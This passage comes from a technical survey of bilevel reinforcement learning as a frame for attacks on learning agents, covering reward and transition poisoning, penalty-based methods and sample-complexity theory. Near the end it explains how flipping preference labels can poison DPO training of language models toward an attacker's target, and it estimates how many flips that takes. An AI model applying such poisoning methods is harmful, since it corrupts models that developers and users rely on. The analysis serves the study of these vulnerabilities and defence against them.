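With a large λ, the attacker can see that its change is helping. As λ shrinks, the learner becomes almost greedy and this feedback disappears again.

### Attacks that have to make things worse first

The fast adaptive attack on the five-position chain first teaches the learner the wrong action in three of the four target positions. An attacker that chose each change for its immediate effect on the target positions would never start this way.

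A planning attacker can find such a route only if it gives enough weight to later rounds. With the constant discount factor of 0.90 that suited γDDPG's 15-round attacks, a result 30 rounds away gets about 4% of the weight of an immediate one. A higher discount factor would give that result more weight, but the attacker would then rely more on uncertain predictions.

### When the learner has several best policies

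Suppose two actions, a and b, give the same reward. The attacker wants the learner to take b and can add a bonus x to its reward. Let y be the probability that the learner takes b, and let the attack cost be |x| + (1 − y). If x is positive, the learner takes b and the cost is x, so a smaller positive bonus is always better. But at x = 0 the learner may take a, which would raise the cost to 1. There is then no best value of x, and the slope of the cost is never zero.

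This small example has both defects that *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) describes for lower-level problems that are convex but may have several solutions: the upper-level objective can be discontinuous, and it may have no stationary points. The margin in Rakhsha and colleagues' attacks solves the problem by requiring x to be at least m. The attacker then has to make x as large as m, but can be certain of the result. SWAAP has no such margin, so its attacker can't be certain.

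### Strategies that fit only one learner

An attacker trained repeatedly on the same starting learner may find a strategy that works only on that learner. In the γDDPG study, the method that was most accurate during training fell behind in new attacks, half of which were on learners with new random seeds.

Thoma and colleagues build variety into the objective. Their upper level minimises

F(x) = E over ξ of f(x, π\*(x, ξ), ξ),

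where x is the alteration and ξ, the *context*, is a random influence outside the upper level's control. The context can stand for the weather, for example, or for learners with different goals. One x must then work well on average for all of them.

Thoma and colleagues tested this in a grid with four rooms. The learner had one of two goals, with equal probability, and the upper level could impose small penalties to make it pass through a certain cell. For one goal, this took only small changes. Their method steered learners with either goal, whereas the two methods they compared it with succeeded only with the easier one. One of these had full access to the environment and calculated its gradients exactly. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the random noise in their method's updates helped it escape poor solutions.

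The context does not cover every difference between learners. The formula represents each learner by its best policy π\*(x, ξ), which does not depend on the learner's starting estimates, but those estimates were what changed between seeds in the γDDPG tests.

### What penalty methods guarantee

The theory of bilevel reinforcement learning was mostly developed for other uses, such as learning a reward function from human preferences, setting taxes or designing contracts. It also applies to an attacker that chooses one alteration x and cares about the learner's final policy π\*(x). Most results guarantee that an algorithm approaches a stationary point of f(x, π\*(x)), where no small change to x helps to first order, but such a point may still be a poor attack.

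Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, replace the two levels with one problem:

min over x and π of f(x, π) + λ × [best return possible under x − return of π under x].

The bracketed term is the same gap that BOME keeps close to zero, and λ is a penalty weight unrelated to entropy. The upper level now optimizes over the policy as well as the alteration, with a penalty if the learner could do better than that policy.

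The two-action example shows why the weight λ has to be large. Suppose the attacker lowers the reward for a by x and wants to minimise x plus the probability that the learner takes a. With λ = 0.5, the optimal solution is to change nothing and assume that the learner takes b anyway, because the 0.6 the learner would lose adds a penalty of only 0.3. With λ = 2, the optimal solution is x = 0.6, which is correct except that it leaves the learner indifferent between a and b. The formulation assumes that such ties are broken in the attacker's favour. A real attacker cannot rely on that, so it would need to lower the reward by more than 0.6.

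Shen and colleagues prove that, if f always lies between −C/2 and C/2, a penalty weight λ of C/δ keeps the learner's loss to about δ. For example, if f lies between −1 and 1, a weight of 200 keeps the loss to about 0.01. Larger weights require smaller steps, so the number of upper-level updates grows in proportion to λ. A second penalty, based on the values of individual actions, needs a weight that grows only with 1/√δ.

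The convergence theorem covers changes to transitions as well as rewards. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that regularisation makes the best policy unique, and that every policy can reach every state. The algorithm must also find a nearly optimal policy for each new x. Deep learners generally fail these conditions, but the method can still work with them. Shen and colleagues used it to train neural networks from preference labels on Atari games, which fall outside the theorem's assumptions. It scored higher than the standard 2017 approach on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man and about the same on Seaquest.

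### Learning only from the learner's behaviour

Thoma and colleagues calculate how the best policy responds to x without a Hessian. With entropy regularisation, the response has a simple formula:

dπ\*(a | s)/dx = (1/λ) × π\*(a | s) × (derivative of a's advantage with respect to x).

An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state, and λ is again the size of the entropy bonus. The upper level can estimate all of this from the learner's trajectories, whatever algorithm the learner uses. After T updates, the expected squared gradient of F is of order 1/√T, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many updates.

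The guarantee requires that, after each change to x, the learner's action probabilities in every state be close to those of its best policy, with an error that also shrinks as 1/√T. After 10,000 updates, this means an error of about one percentage point, up to a constant factor. Thoma and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning and several other tabular methods can achieve this. Deep Q-networks and PPO have no such proof, and in most of the sequential attacks the learner had not finished training when the attacker made its next change.

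The method treats the learner as a black box, but not the environment. If x changes the transitions, the gradient includes the derivative of log P, as in SWAAP's transition-gradient theorem. The upper level therefore needs to know how x affects the transition probabilities, knowledge that DBB-EPA was designed to do without. The proof also requires this derivative to be bounded, which rules out changes that make an impossible outcome possible and changes to deterministic dynamics.

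### How much data the theory asks for

Other results bound the number of environment steps an algorithm needs before the squared gradient of the upper objective falls to ε. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first such bound for continuous states and actions. It grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so making ε ten times smaller raises the bound about 1,000-fold.

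Their proof relies on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. In its usual form, the condition requires the squared gradient of the learner's objective to be at least some positive constant times the objective's distance from its best value. When the condition holds, the learner can stop only at an optimal policy.

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition can fail even for smooth policies that give every action a positive probability. They construct a policy whose gradient is zero although better policies exist. Deep learners also get stuck in practice, as the cheap-talk adversary's learners seem to have done.

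The 2026 paper replaces this condition with a weaker property that it derives. A strong penalty keeps the learner close to a reference policy, where its objective has a single best point. The required data then grow only as 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller takes about 100 times as much data. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) had reached the same rate in July with a different method.

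Part of the November improvement comes from reusing data. The algorithm estimates how the learner would respond to a change by comparing two slightly different policies and dividing the difference in their results by c, the distance between the policies. If each result comes from its own trajectories and has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 141 when c = 0.01. If both results come from the same trajectories, suitably reweighted, most of the noise cancels before the division. The algorithm can therefore use a very small c, which makes the estimate more accurate, without needing more data.

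In an artificial problem that met all the assumptions, the error fell roughly as the theorem predicts. The researchers also adapted the method to a simulated walking robot, where it achieved higher average returns than the 2025 method over five random seeds.

The theorem barely applies to attacks on deep learners. It lets the upper level change only the rewards, so it does not cover terrain attacks or SWAAP. The number of actions must be finite, and the learner must estimate values from fixed features that can represent the true values exactly. The upper level also has to run the learner's training itself. The strong penalty largely rules out target policies far from the reference. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) observes that most analyses still need smoothness, convexity or similarly strong conditions at the lower level.

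None of these theorems covers an attacker that chooses each tweak in response to a learner that is still training. The algorithms change x many times, but their guarantees apply to a single x and the learner's best response to it. The greedy learner in the two-action example never reaches that response.

### Selecting environments instead of designing them

Thoma and colleagues list environment design among the applications of bilevel reinforcement learning. The designer's goal is to find training environments that prepare a learner for tasks it has never seen. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by training a neural network to build mazes that two learners try to solve. The network's reward is the amount by which one learner outscores the other, so it gains nothing from a maze that neither can solve. The network has some of the same problems as an attacker.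 It gets its reward only after it has placed all the walls, and the learners keep changing while it trains.

Prioritised Level Replay (2021) works without a trained designer. It generates mazes at random, estimates how much the learner could still gain from each, and reuses those with the highest estimates. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that learners trained this way did better on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks than learners trained by PAIRED's designer. ACCEL, a 2022 successor, also makes small random edits to the mazes it keeps.

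An attacker could likewise generate tweaks at random and keep those that work on a proxy learner. This is most likely to succeed when many tweaks would work. Many mazes can teach a learner to find its way around, but few random terrains would teach it one particular route. SWAAP's attacker only had to cause damage, and random targets caused more damage than carefully chosen ones on the push task.

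### Language models trained on preferences

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who flips some of these labels before training starts. The learner uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the responses labelled as preferred. The attacker looks for the smallest number of flips that brings the trained policy close to a target.

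The analysis assumes that a fixed list of features, ψ(s, a), describes response a to prompt s, and that training changes only the weights on these features. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient of the training objective by

± β [ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, a′)],

where a and a′ are the two responses, β is a setting of DPO, and the sign depends on the original label. The shift is the same whatever the learner's current weights are. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts cancel the gradient that the clean data would produce at the target. As in the one-shot attacks on tables, knowing the target in advance removes the need to simulate the learner.

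The attacker still has to find the right set of labels, and even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But a lower bound on the number of flips is easy to calculate. Each feature vector has a norm of at most 1, so flipping one label can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If β is 0.1 and the gradient to be cancelled has a norm of 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

When training changes the whole network, the effect of flipping a label depends on the current weights, so an attacker could benefit from reacting during training, particularly if the model keeps generating new responses for people to compare. An attacker who supplied some of the labels could choose them based on how far the model had already moved. Each batch of labels would be a tweak, and each attack round would end with an update to the model.

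*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, from 2025, applies the sequential form to language models in training. It adapts M-FOS so that one language-model agent learns to influence how another learns while they play repeated games. The shaping agent does not tamper with the other agent's rewards or data.
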